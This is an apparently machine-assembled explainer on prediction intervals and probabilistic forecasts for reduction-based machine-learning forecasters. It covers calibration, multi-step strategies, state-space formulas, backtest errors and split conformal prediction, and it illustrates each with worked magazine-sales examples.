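# Prediction intervals and probabilistic forecasts for machine-learning forecasters

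## Point forecasts, prediction intervals and calibration

Forecasting a time series means estimating future values of a quantity from its past values, for example next month's sales from the sales of earlier months. A point forecast is a single number for each future date, and many machine-learning forecasters return only this. A probabilistic forecast also gives the probability of other values. Meteorologists routinely issue probabilistic forecasts, and the Bank of England publishes its inflation forecast as a distribution.

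Suppose a planner has several years of monthly sales for a magazine and a forecast of 500 copies for next month, and must decide how many to stock. Each copy costs 10 cents, sells for $1.50 and is worthless once the month ends. (*Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online book on demand forecasting, uses these figures for a baker's bagels.) An extra copy earns $1.40 if somebody wants it and loses 10 cents if nobody does. It therefore pays to add copies until the probability that the stock covers all demand reaches 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%.

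A point forecast of 500 copies is not enough to determine how many the planner should stock. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 80, and a sale earns $1.40 while a leftover loses 10 cents, the planner should stock 618 copies. With a standard deviation of 20, the planner should stock about 530. If the standard deviation is 80 but a sale earns 10 cents and a leftover loses $1.40, the planner should stock about 380.

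The planner needs a predictive distribution, which gives the forecaster's probabilities for all possible values of the outcome. A quantile of that distribution is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability, so 618 is the 93% quantile of demand. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Most intervals leave equal probability on either side, so an 80% interval usually runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. These percentages are easy to mix up because the upper limit of a 90% interval is then the 95% quantile.

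Every such forecast has an origin, the last date whose data the forecaster may use, and a horizon h, the number of steps from the origin to the forecast date. The longest horizon is H. The documentation of sktime, an open-source Python toolbox for time series, gives an example with monthly airline passengers, in thousands, and an origin of December 1960. The 90% interval for January 1961 (h = 1) is 418 to 464. For December 1961 (h = 12), it is more than twice as wide, at 395 to 503. Intervals normally widen with the horizon because the errors of the intervening months build up.

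A forecast error is the outcome minus a forecast made before the outcome was known, whereas a fitted residual is the outcome minus the model's value on its training data. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, reports that for neural networks fitted to the airline series, the standard deviation of the one-step forecast errors was about twice that of the residuals, and the ratio was higher for more complicated networks. In such cases, an interval whose width is based on residuals will be much too narrow.

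A prediction interval is also different from a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about a fixed but unknown parameter such as average demand. Suppose demand varies independently around a steady level with a standard deviation of 80, and the planner has 100 months of records. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 484 to 516, while the 95% prediction interval for next month's demand runs from about 342 to 658. More records would narrow the confidence interval towards a point but barely change the prediction interval, because demand would still vary from month to month even if the planner knew the average exactly.

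### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of many calibrated 90% intervals, about 90% should contain their outcomes. The share that do is called the coverage. Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals or distributions, and it depends only on the forecasts. Most later work follows the principle that Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

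Forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration because sharpness alone is trivial to achieve, by issuing intervals of zero width. Calibration alone is nearly as easy. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a "climatological" forecaster, who always issues the historical distribution and ignores current conditions. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, each case has a "current state" drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome drawn from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the state and issues the second distribution. The climatological forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes pooled across all cases.

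| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The two forecasts have about the same coverage, but the climatological intervals are 41% wider. They also don't change over time, so a magazine planner who relied on them would stock the same number of copies in February as in December.

Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, state that forecasts should be as sharp, or narrow, as the available information allows while remaining calibrated. A forecaster who cannot observe the state should therefore not issue the ideal forecaster's intervals. In 2007, Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast. They also constructed a two-period example in which forecasts satisfy an averaged calibration condition despite having less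 total variance than the true distributions. Errors can cancel out in an average, so whether forecasts appear calibrated can depend a good deal on which cases are included.

### Marginal, conditional and joint coverage

Marginal coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the outcome, calculated over all cases. If a planner issues a 90% prediction interval every month for ten years and 108 of the 120 intervals contain the outcome, marginal coverage is 90%.

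Conditional coverage means that intervals contain the outcome at the stated rate within each kind of case. Suppose that of those 120 intervals, 106 of the 110 for ordinary months contained the outcome, but only 2 of the 10 for December did. The total is still 108, but the planner's intervals are somewhat too wide for most of the year and nearly useless in December, when the most is at stake. The climatological forecaster has the same defect. Its 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33, which contains 98% of outcomes when the current state is 0 and only 63% when the state is 2. Good conditional coverage requires intervals whose width or position changes with circumstances. Chatfield describes the aim as intervals that are narrow in stable times and wider in volatile ones.

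Joint coverage is the probability that the outcomes at all horizons fall inside their intervals. If twelve monthly intervals each have 95% coverage and misses occur independently, the probability that all twelve months fall inside is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Real forecast errors tend to be related from month to month, and depending on how, joint coverage could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. A planner who relies on the 95% figure when signing an annual contract may therefore face close to even odds that at least one month falls outside its interval.

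Conformal prediction sets interval widths from ranked past errors. Its coverage is guaranteed if past and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Point Forecasts* that the guarantee is marginal in the method's standard form. It does not automatically hold within each kind of case or across all horizons together.

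### Forecasting from a table of lagged values

Most regression algorithms do not model time. They take a table in which each row contains inputs and a target, and they learn to estimate the target from the inputs. Reduction converts a forecasting problem into such a table. *Forecasting with sktime* (Löning and Király, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to cut the series into fixed-length windows and stack them as rows. An ordinary regression model used this way is called a reduction-based learner.

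For example, eight months of sales might be 25, 18, 27, 24, 20, 30, 21 and 31. With two lags (the values one and two months earlier), they give six rows.

| Target month | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 27 |
| 4 | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| 5 | 27 | 24 | 20 |
| 6 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| 7 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 | 30 | 21 | 31 |

The rows overlap, although they look like ordinary regression data. The value 24 from month 4 is the target in one row, lag 1 in the next and lag 2 in the row after that. Regression usually assumes independent rows, and Löning and Király warn that people often mistake a model's score on the regression task for its forecasting performance.

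Any algorithm can learn from this table. A nearest-neighbour rule is the easiest to follow by hand. It finds the past row whose lags are closest to the current ones and copies that row's target. For month 9, the current lags are 21 and 31. The closest row is month 7, with lags of 20 and 30, so the forecast is its target, 21. Forecasting more than one month ahead requires a multi-step strategy.

The recursive strategy keeps the one-step model and feeds each forecast back in as an input. For month 10, the lags are 31 and the previous forecast, 21. The closest row is that of month 8, so the forecast is 31. For month 11, both lags are forecasts, 21 and 31, and the rule returns 21 again. The forecasts then alternate between 21 and 31 indefinitely. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, identify this as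 the weak point of recursion: once the horizon exceeds the number of lags, all the inputs are forecasts, and early errors propagate into all later forecasts.

The direct strategy trains a separate model for each horizon, each with its own target column. For the forecast two months ahead, each row's target moves one month later, and the last row drops out because its new target lies in the future. The row with lags 20 and 30 is still the closest, and its new target is 31. For the forecast three months ahead, that row drops out as well. The closest remaining row has lags 18 and 27, and its target is 30.

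The multi-output strategy trains one model that returns all H values together. Each row now needs three targets, and only the first four rows have them. The closest of these is again the row with lags 18 and 27, which was followed by sales of 24, 20 and 30.

| Strategy | Month 9 | Month 10 | Month 11 | Models for H horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 21 | 31 | 21 | 1 |
| Direct | 21 | 31 | 30 | H |
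| Multi-output | 24 | 20 | 30 | 1 |

The same learner and the same eight numbers therefore produce three different forecasts. The multi-output path repeats a sequence of sales that actually occurred. The direct path combines values from two different sequences because nothing makes its models agree. Ben Taieb and colleagues note that the direct approach can produce a broken curve where the best forecast is a smooth trend. To keep its path coherent, the multi-output model has to use the same structure at every horizon and, in this example, discard the two most recent rows.

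Researchers have not settled which strategy forecasts best. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared the strategies on the 111 series of the NN5 forecasting competition, using a more refined variant of the nearest-neighbour rule, and found that multi-output strategies performed best. However, they tested only one learner on one collection of series, and the earlier comparisons they reviewed contradict each other.

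*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) shows that, contrary to the textbook account, recursion does not always have more bias (systematic error from a model of the wrong shape) and less variance (sensitivity to the particular training sample) than the direct strategy. A linear one-step rule that multiplies lag 1 by *b*₁ and lag 2 by *b*₂ becomes, when applied twice, a two-step rule with coefficients *b*₁² + *b*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂. Matching any desired pair of two-step coefficients means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real solution. Recursion can therefore represent every two-step rule that a direct linear model can, although choosing *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise one-step error may not produce the best two-step rule.

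With nonlinear models, feeding the output back in as input can create terms that a direct model of the same form lacks, and either approach can have the larger bias. Green and colleagues trained small neural networks from 50 random starts to forecast two steps ahead on ETTm1, a common benchmark series. The recursive networks had lower error and higher variance than the direct ones, contradicting both parts of the textbook account.

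Newer designs do not fit neatly into the direct or recursive category. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, make the horizon an input, so a single model can forecast at any horizon h, including horizons absent from its training. At the highest noise level in their simulations, the model's variance was roughly 40 to 55% below that of direct models. Recursion still had the lower total error on the one linear process they tried.

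The choice of forecasting strategy affects prediction intervals as well as accuracy. A planner using direct models could attach a well-calibrated interval to each of months 9, 10 and 11 and still not know whether a bad month 9 makes a bad month 10 more likely. Joint coverage depends on that relationship. A multi-output point forecast doesn't provide it either, because it gives one coherent path and no probabilities for the others.

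## Why reduction-based learners lack the intervals that state-space models supply

A state-space model describes a series through hidden quantities, such as its current level, and an explicit law for the random shocks that move them. A planner can use these to calculate how wide the interval should be at each horizon and whether a bad month 9 makes a bad month 10 more likely. A reduction-based learner has no such law for the shocks. Exponential smoothing illustrates the difference, because for decades most versions of it were also only rules for producing point forecasts.

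### The interval of simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing tracks the level of a series and uses the latest level as the forecast for every future date. After each outcome, the level moves a fraction α of the way towards that outcome. For a magazine with a level of 500 copies and an α of 0.5, sales of 510 copies raise the level to 505.

OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, part of an online forecasting textbook, gives the two equations that turn this rule into a statistical model:

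*y*ₜ = *ℓ*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

*ℓ*ₜ = *ℓ*ₜ₋₁ + *αε*ₜ

Each outcome *y*ₜ is the previous level *ℓ*ₜ₋₁ plus a shock *ε*ₜ, and a fraction α of the shock passes permanently into the level. The shocks are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Let *ℓ*₀ be the level at the forecast origin. The next three outcomes are then:

*y*₁ = *ℓ*₀ + *ε*₁

*y*₂ = *ℓ*₀ + *αε*₁ + *ε*₂

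*y*₃ = *ℓ*₀ + *αε*₁ + *αε*₂ + *ε*₃

The forecast for all three is *ℓ*₀, because future shocks average zero. The forecast error at horizon h is therefore the last shock plus α times the sum of the earlier ones. The variances of independent shocks add. The last shock contributes σ² and each of the h − 1 earlier shocks contributes α²σ², so the variance of the h-step error is σ²[1 + α²(h − 1)].

With σ = 10 copies, α = 0.5 and a level of 500, the formula gives these intervals:

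| Horizon | Standard deviation of the error | 90% interval | Coverage if the width stays at its one-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 484 to 516 | 90% |
| 2 | 11.2 | 482 to 518 | 86% |
| 6 | 15.0 | 475 to 525 | 73% |
| 12 | 19.4 | 468 to 532 | 60% |

If a planner measured only the one-step error and used the same interval width all year, the "90%" intervals would contain about 60% of outcomes by month 12.

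How fast the interval widens depends on α. If α is 0, shocks don't affect the level and the width is the same at every horizon. If α is 1, every shock is permanent, the series is a random walk, and the variance is hσ². Chatfield warns against some writers' suggestion to use hσ² as an all-purpose approximation. In the example, hσ² would give a standard deviation of 34.6 at twelve months and an interval almost 80% too wide.

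Models with more components have longer formulas. The textbook section *Forecasting with ETS models* lists them for models with additive trends and seasons (ETS stands for error, trend and seasonal). If the magazine's sales also have a slope, and each shock changes that slope by 0.1 times the shock's size, the standard deviation at twelve months rises from 19.4 to 39.3.

The equations also determine how forecast errors at different horizons are correlated. The shock *ε*₁ appears in the errors for both month 1 and month 2, so those errors have a correlation of α/√(1 + α²), or 0.45 in the example. The errors for months 11 and 12 share eleven shocks and have a correlation of 0.83. A planner can use these correlations to calculate joint coverage.

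The original smoothing rules came with none of this. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, date the rules to the 1950s and the key papers on a general statistical framework to 1997 and 2002. (Chatfield cites a 1967 source for the simple formula above.) The 2002 paper, first released as the working paper *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000), matched each rule in an extended family to a state-space model that produces the same forecasts, which made prediction intervals available for all of them. Most reduction-based learners still lack such a model, as the smoothing rules once did. They need a probability distribution for the shocks, a reliable measure of the size of errors, and a way to carry uncertainty from one step to the next.

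### A law for the shocks

A regression model trained to minimise squared error estimates the average outcome for given inputs. This training requires no assumption about how outcomes scatter around that average, and the trained model includes no such assumption.

Point forecasts alone don't determine an interval, because models with different error distributions can produce the same forecasts. OTexts gives a second model for simple exponential smoothing, in which shocks are proportional to the level instead of additive. With the same α and starting level, it produces the same point forecasts as the additive model. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 copies in the additive model and 2% of the level in the proportional one. At a level of 500, both give a one-step 90% interval of 484 to 516. At a level of 1,000, the additive interval still extends 16 copies either side of the forecast, while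 the proportional interval extends 33.

The shape of the distribution is also unspecified. Chatfield notes that errors are often skewed when a series cannot fall below zero and grows by percentages, in which case a symmetric interval is wrong even if its width is right. The predictive distribution of a nonlinear model is generally not normal and can have two peaks, so a sensible 90% "interval" may consist of two separate ranges.

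A planner can of course just assume normal shocks of constant size and attach them to any learner. That still leaves σ to estimate.

### Overfitted residuals

The spread of the fitted residuals, the obvious estimate of σ, can be badly wrong for a flexible learner. For example, suppose the nearest-neighbour rule is fitted with two lags to the eight months of sales (25, 18, 27, 24, 20, 30, 21 and 31). Every row in the training table is its own closest match, so the rule reproduces all six targets exactly. The residuals are then all zero, and so is the width of the interval.

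Genuine forecasts from earlier origins are very different. Using only the rows available at the time, the rule forecasts 27 for month 6, 24 for month 7 and 20 for month 8. Sales in those months were 30, 21 and 31, so the errors were 3, −3 and 11.

Most learners don't memorise their data this completely, but the same effect appears even in ordinary linear regression. With *n* rows and *p* coefficients, the average squared residual is about σ²(1 − *p*/*n*), while the average squared error on new outcomes is about σ²(1 + *p*/*n*), because the coefficients fit some of the noise in the original data. With 100 rows and 20 coefficients, a nominal 90% interval whose width comes from the raw residuals covers about 82% of new outcomes. With 60 coefficients, forecast errors have twice the standard deviation of the residuals and coverage is about 59%. Chatfield reports roughly the same ratio for neural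 networks on the airline series.

In linear regression, statisticians estimate the error variance σ² by dividing the sum of squared residuals by *n* − *p* instead of *n*, where *p* is the number of parameters. A random forest or a set of boosted trees has no comparably simple parameter count, so an analyst can't correct its residual variance in the same way.

Model selection adds to the problem because when an analyst tries several lag counts and tree depths and keeps the best-fitting combination, part of that fit may be due to chance. Chatfield notes that standard least-squares theory does not apply when an analyst uses the same data to choose a model and to fit it. Errors from forecasts made at past origins, like the three above, avoid this problem if the analyst also repeats the selection at each origin.

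### Uncertainty inside a recursion

Even with the right rule and the right σ, a planner using the recursive strategy would get the wrong forecast from the second step onwards if the rule were nonlinear.

Suppose each value equals *f*(*y*) = *y*²/10, where *y* is the previous value, plus a normal shock with variance 1. The current value is 5 and the learner has found *f* exactly. Its one-step forecast is 25/10 = 2.5, which is correct. The recursive strategy then feeds 2.5 back into *f* and gets 0.625 for the second step.

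But the next value will almost never be exactly 2.5. If the shock is +1, the next value is 3.5 and the rule gives 1.225. If the shock is −1, the next value is 1.5 and the rule gives 0.225. The average of the two results is 0.725, which is also the exact mean with normal shocks. The recursive forecast is too low because the rule squares the value, so a positive shock raises the result more than an equal negative shock lowers it.

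Ben Taieb and Atiya show in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting* that this gap is approximately ½σ²*f*″, where *f*″ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the rule. The gap is zero for a linear rule, which has no curvature. Here *f*″ is 0.2, which gives the missing 0.1. More training data does not remove the gap, because the learner already has the right one-step rule. A sufficiently flexible direct model, trained on outcomes two steps ahead, would approach 0.725.

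They also derive the variance of the two-step outcome around its true mean, σ²[1 + (*f*′)²] + ½σ⁴(*f*″)², where *f*′ is the slope of the rule at the one-step forecast. In the example, the slope at 2.5 is 0.5, and the variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.27. If the current value were 10 instead of 5, the one-step forecast would be 10, the slope there would be 2, and the variance would be 5.02. The two-step interval therefore needs to be about twice as wide when the current value is 10 as when it is 5, whereas simple exponential smoothing needs only one width per horizon.

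The interval can also get narrower at longer horizons. With a starting value of 5, the variance drops from 1.27 at step two to about 1.06 at step three, because the rule is nearly flat around zero, so earlier shocks mostly die out there. Chatfield notes that this can happen with nonlinear models in general.

Slopes don't help with the learners people most often use on lag tables, nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees, because these produce step functions, which are flat except where they jump. In the magazine example, the nearest-neighbour forecast for month 9 is 21, and feeding 21 back in gives 31 for month 10. Suppose month 9 is off by one of the three past errors, so that sales are 24, 18 or 32. The rule then gives 31, 31 or 20 for month 10. The third case lowers the forecast by 11 copies, an effect that the zero slope at 21 misses. Simulating many possible paths, with a shock added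 at each step, would reveal such cases.

Recursion also feeds the learner forecasts, which vary less than the real sales it was trained on. If each value is half the previous one plus a shock, one-step forecasts have half the standard deviation of the real values. A learner that wasn't trained on such smooth inputs may respond to them in ways that its one-step errors don't reflect.

Direct models avoid all of this because they use only observed values as inputs. A planner can measure each model's error separately and give each horizon its own interval width. However, direct models have no equivalent of the correlations of 0.45 and 0.83 above.

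### Bias and variance of recursive and direct forecasts

A prediction interval has to allow for more than future shocks. Green and colleagues split the expected squared error of a multi-step forecast into three parts:

- noise, which remains even with the best possible forecast;
- a structural gap, which is the squared distance between the best possible forecast and the best one that the model family can express;
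- estimation variance, which comes from having only a finite training sample.

The exponential smoothing formula accounts only for noise. If the textbook rule that recursion produces more bias and direct training more variance were reliable, a planner would know to look for off-centre intervals with recursion and unstable ones with direct training.

The paper proves that, for linear models with two lags, recursion can match any direct rule over two steps. The proof does not carry over to a single lag, where the textbook rule about bias can hold, because a one-step coefficient *b* becomes *b*² over two steps and *b*² cannot be negative. Suppose each month's value is −0.8 times the value two months earlier, plus a shock with variance 1. A direct model with one lag can learn the coefficient −0.8, and its two-step error variance is 1. The best recursive model with one lag has *b* = 0 and always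 forecasts the average, so its error variance is 2.78.

Estimation errors also pass through the recursion. A small error in *b* becomes an error about 2*b* times as large in *b*², so it nearly doubles if *b* is 0.9 and shrinks by 40% if *b* is 0.3. Green and colleagues generalise this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the multi-step coefficients with respect to the one-step coefficients. The estimation variance of recursion is approximately the one-step estimation variance multiplied by a factor, above or below one, calculated from that matrix.

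A factor above one does not by itself make recursion worse than direct training, because direct training also has estimation errors. If the series follows a one-lag model with *b* = 0.9, the estimated two-step coefficient has a large-sample variance of about 0.62/*n* under recursion and 0.65/*n* under direct training. With *b* = 0.3, the figures are 0.33/*n* and 1.16/*n*. Recursion therefore has the lower variance in this well-behaved case, consistent with the textbook rule.

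Green and colleagues tested their variance formula on simulated series with two lags, using 10,000 training rows and 50 repetitions for each setting. The formula matched the simulations almost perfectly when there was hardly any measurement noise, but the match got worse as that noise increased, because noisy inputs distort the regression coefficients. Recursive forecasts tended to be more accurate than direct ones when most of the randomness came from shocks to the series itself, and less accurate when most of it came from measurement.

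Recursion creates extra terms in a nonlinear rule but restricts their coefficients. In Green and colleagues' example, a one-step rule has three terms, one for each of two lags and one for their product. Applying it twice produces five terms, but the original three coefficients determine all five new ones, so many combinations of the five are impossible.

The neural-network test on ETTm1, in which the recursive networks had lower error and higher variance, is weaker evidence against the textbook rule than it first appears. Green and colleagues trained the recursive networks on two-step error, running each network twice and adjusting its weights based on the final result, whereas the usual recursive strategy trains a model only on one-step error. They also measured "variance" as the spread of test error across random starts, rather than how much forecasts vary between training samples. Finally,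 the networks had only two hidden units, because they wanted capacity to be the limiting factor.

Ben Taieb and Atiya had already found problems with the rule when they tested the ordinary recursive strategy. They generated 2,000 training series from each of three artificial processes, at lengths of 50, 100 and 400, and forecast them with nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks. One-step recursion generally had the highest variance of the strategies they compared, and its bias was sometimes the highest and sometimes the lowest. Direct models improved relative to the others as the series got longer, and generally had the lowest bias at length 400. Recursion did well with neural networks when the process was linear or was itself a small neural network, because the learner could then represent the true one-step function.

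The textbook rule is therefore a poor basis for adjusting intervals, because it holds in some simple linear cases but fails in several nonlinear ones, and a planner rarely knows which kind of series they have. Measuring the chosen strategy's errors at each horizon is safer.

### Why classical intervals are also too narrow

The interval from a state-space model is exact only if the model is right, its parameters are known and the future behaves like the past. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of uncertainty: the random shocks, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past will continue. The usual intervals account only for the shocks. Chatfield's overlapping list of reasons why intervals are too narrow adds non-normal errors, outliers and mistakes in the data, and explanatory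 variables that must also be forecast.

Error in estimated parameters matters most for short series and long horizons. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, which changes at each step by a constant *c* plus a random shock with variance σ². If *c* is estimated from *n* past changes, the *h*-step error variance is σ²(*h* + *h*²/*n*), but the standard formula gives only σ²*h*. With 50 observations and a horizon of 40, as in the post's simulated series, a nominal 95% interval that ignores the second term contains the actual value only about 85% of the time.

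Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured the same effect for a model with a level, a trend and seasonality. They simulated series from the model, fitted the correct model to each, and calculated intervals as if the estimated parameters were the true ones. For quarterly series, coverage averaged 68% of the nominal level with 16 observations, 83% with 36 and 92% with 72. When they drew the parameters from an estimated distribution instead of fixing them, the figures rose to 89%, 91% and 95%.

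Chatfield considers parameter uncertainty minor compared with other problems once a series has more than about 50 observations. Snyder and his co-authors found a larger shortfall with 72 quarters of data than this suggests, but their model has three smoothing parameters and six starting values to estimate, far more than simple exponential smoothing.

Prediction intervals fall further below their nominal coverage when the form of the model is unknown. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) reports a simulation with 10,000 series from an ARIMA model, which forecasts changes in a series from earlier changes and earlier shocks. Each series had 90 observations for fitting and 10 for testing. When the software was given the number of lags and differences, coverage was only just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When it chose them from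 the data, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon increased. These conditions were favourable, because the software searched within the right family of models and the process never changed.

Chatfield recounts a case in which the right model family was unknown. The statistician David Draper examined ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is the only part that analysts normally count. An interval based on that part alone is less than half as wide as it should be.

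Large collections of real series show the combined effect. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, studied 1,001 series from an early forecasting competition. During fitting, about the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals, but in actual forecasting the share was much higher for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Hyndman reports that in the 2002 paper on exponential smoothing, nominal 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes in data held back from fitting, so they missed roughly three to six times as often as they should have. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have needed to be about 30% to 85% wider.

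Chatfield still preferred the theoretical formula where one exists, because it is simple and works well enough on well-behaved series. He recommended 90% or 80% intervals over 95% ones, since the extreme tails are the least reliable part of the distribution, and he wanted forecasters to state their assumptions to the user. Reduction-based learners are also subject to every source of uncertainty on Hyndman's list, usually with more parameters to estimate and more settings to choose. Neither kind of model handles a sudden change in the underlying process well, such as the 1973 oil crisis, and Chatfield thought no method of computing intervals was likely to.

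## Building intervals from backtest errors

A backtest measures how wrong a forecaster would have been in the past. It makes forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each, and compares them with what happened. The errors then set the width of the interval around the next forecast. This method works with any model that produces point forecasts, and it doesn't assume a probability distribution for the shocks.

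### The backtest

1. Choose the past origins. The first one must leave enough earlier data to train on.
2. At each origin, either refit the model on the data up to that date or keep using one frozen model.
3. Forecast every horizon from 1 to H with the same strategy (recursive, direct or multi-output) as in the real forecast.
4. Subtract the forecasts from the outcomes and store the errors in a table with one row per origin and one column per horizon.
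5. In each column, find the quantile of the errors that matches the nominal level.
6. Forecast from the latest origin and add that quantile to the forecast for the same horizon.

The eight months of magazine sales are enough for a very small table of backtest errors. From month 5, the recursive nearest-neighbour rule forecasts 27, 24 and 20 for the next three months, while actual sales were 30, 21 and 31. Refitting the rule at months 6 and 7 fills in the other rows.

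| Origin | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | 3 | −3 | 11 |
| Month 6 | −3 | 11 | not yet known |
| Month 7 | 11 | not yet known | not yet known |

*conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) describes an R package that stores errors in this form. An h-step error becomes available only h steps after its origin, so longer horizons have fewer errors. With 120 months of data and a first origin at month 60, there are 60 one-step errors but only 49 twelve-step errors.

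The separate columns let the interval widen with the horizon without a formula. They also capture any error the recursion adds, including the jumps a nearest-neighbour rule or decision tree makes when a forecast replaces a real value as an input.

Refitting at every origin is closest to practice if the planner retrains the model every month. It can take a lot of computation, since 60 origins and twelve direct models mean 720 training runs. The early models also have less data than the current one, so their errors may be too large. The rolling procedure in Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga (2026), *Conformal Prediction Tools in R*, keeps the training window at a fixed length, which makes the errors more comparable but discards old data.

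A frozen model needs only one training run, but it isn't trained on the months that the planner sets aside for measuring errors. The *Conformal Models* in Darts, another Python forecasting library, work this way. They take a trained global model (one model for many series) and calculate its errors at past origins, whose spacing the user can choose. Those origins need to come after the training data, because otherwise the errors are fitted residuals again.

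### Signed errors and pooled errors

An interval built from absolute errors extends equally far above and below the forecast, while signed errors let the two sides have different widths. For a 90% interval, the planner adds the 5% quantile of the signed errors to the forecast to get the lower limit and the 95% quantile to get the upper limit.

Signed errors are better than absolute errors when forecasts are biased or errors are skewed. Suppose a learner's forecasts are 10 copies too low on average, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20. The 90% interval from absolute errors is the forecast plus or minus 37 copies, and about 9% of outcomes fall above it and 1% below. The interval from signed errors runs from 23 copies below the forecast to 43 above, which is about 11% narrower and leaves 5% of outcomes on each side. However, each limit depends on a more extreme quantile,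 which takes more errors to estimate.

A planner who needs only a stock level can skip the lower limit. The magazine planner, who wanted the 93% quantile of demand, would add the 93% quantile of the signed errors to the forecast.

A single series often has too few errors, so the planner can pool errors from several series, rescaling them first if the series differ in scale. Suppose one magazine's errors have a standard deviation of 20 copies and another's have a standard deviation of 200, and the planner pools equal numbers of both without rescaling. The 90% quantile of the pooled absolute errors is about 256 copies. An interval with that half-width contains almost every outcome for the small magazine but only 80% for the large one, although the average coverage is 90%.

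To avoid this, the planner divides each error by a measure of the series' variability, such as its average monthly change, calculated only from data up to the forecast origin. The planner pools these ratios, takes their quantile, and multiplies it by each series' current variability. In the example, the half-widths become 33 and 329 copies. The pooled errors provide less information than the same number of independent errors would, because one unusual December can produce large errors in every series at once.

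### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction adds a guarantee to this procedure. The planner splits the data, trains a model on the first part, and calculates its *n* absolute errors on the second part, called the calibration set. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the half-width of the interval is the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. With 50 errors and a 90% level, 0.9 × 51 = 45.9, so *k* is 46.

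If the 50 past errors and the new error are exchangeable, and no two are equal, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51 among all 51. The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when the new error is no larger than the 46th smallest past error, which means its rank is 46 or lower. The probability of this is 46/51, or 90.2%.

In general, coverage is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that it is also less than 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only increase coverage. The proof does not require the model to be good or the errors to be normal, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

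The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new error. A planner who instead used the 45th smallest of the 50 errors, because 45 is 90% of 50, would get coverage of 45/51, or 88.2%.

The 90.2% is also an average over the sets of 50 errors that the planner might have drawn. If the errors are independent, nine in ten such sets will give a true coverage between about 83% and 96%. With 500 errors, that range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

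### How many errors an interval needs

The rule works only if *k* is no larger than *n*, since there is no 11th smallest error among ten. This requires at least 1/α − 1 errors. With signed errors, each side gets half the allowed misses, so the minimum roughly doubles.

| Nominal level | Absolute errors | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

With the minimum number of past errors, the interval extends to the largest one. With fewer, only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee. A program that returns the largest error anyway can guarantee coverage of only *n*/(*n* + 1) with *n* errors.

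Default settings in common software can fall well below these minimums. MLForecast, a Python library for reduction-based learners from the company Nixtla, uses two backtest windows by default, according to Nixtla's *Conformal Prediction* reference page. That gives each series two errors per horizon, which can guarantee at most 67% coverage. The default method, also used in Nixtla's *conformal prediction* tutorial for a sister library, adds past absolute errors to the new forecast, subtracts them from it, and takes quantiles of the results. It still returns a "95%" interval if the user requests one.

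Nixtla's MLForecast tutorial uses ten windows to forecast electricity-style hourly series 48 hours ahead, and requests 95% intervals. With only ten errors per horizon, the guaranteed coverage is at most 91%. The printed results also look noisy. For the first series and the nearest-neighbour learner, the half-widths of the 95% intervals for the first four hours are 16, 46, 35 and 51. Time of day may explain part of this variation, but with so few errors, one or two nights with large errors can determine the width.

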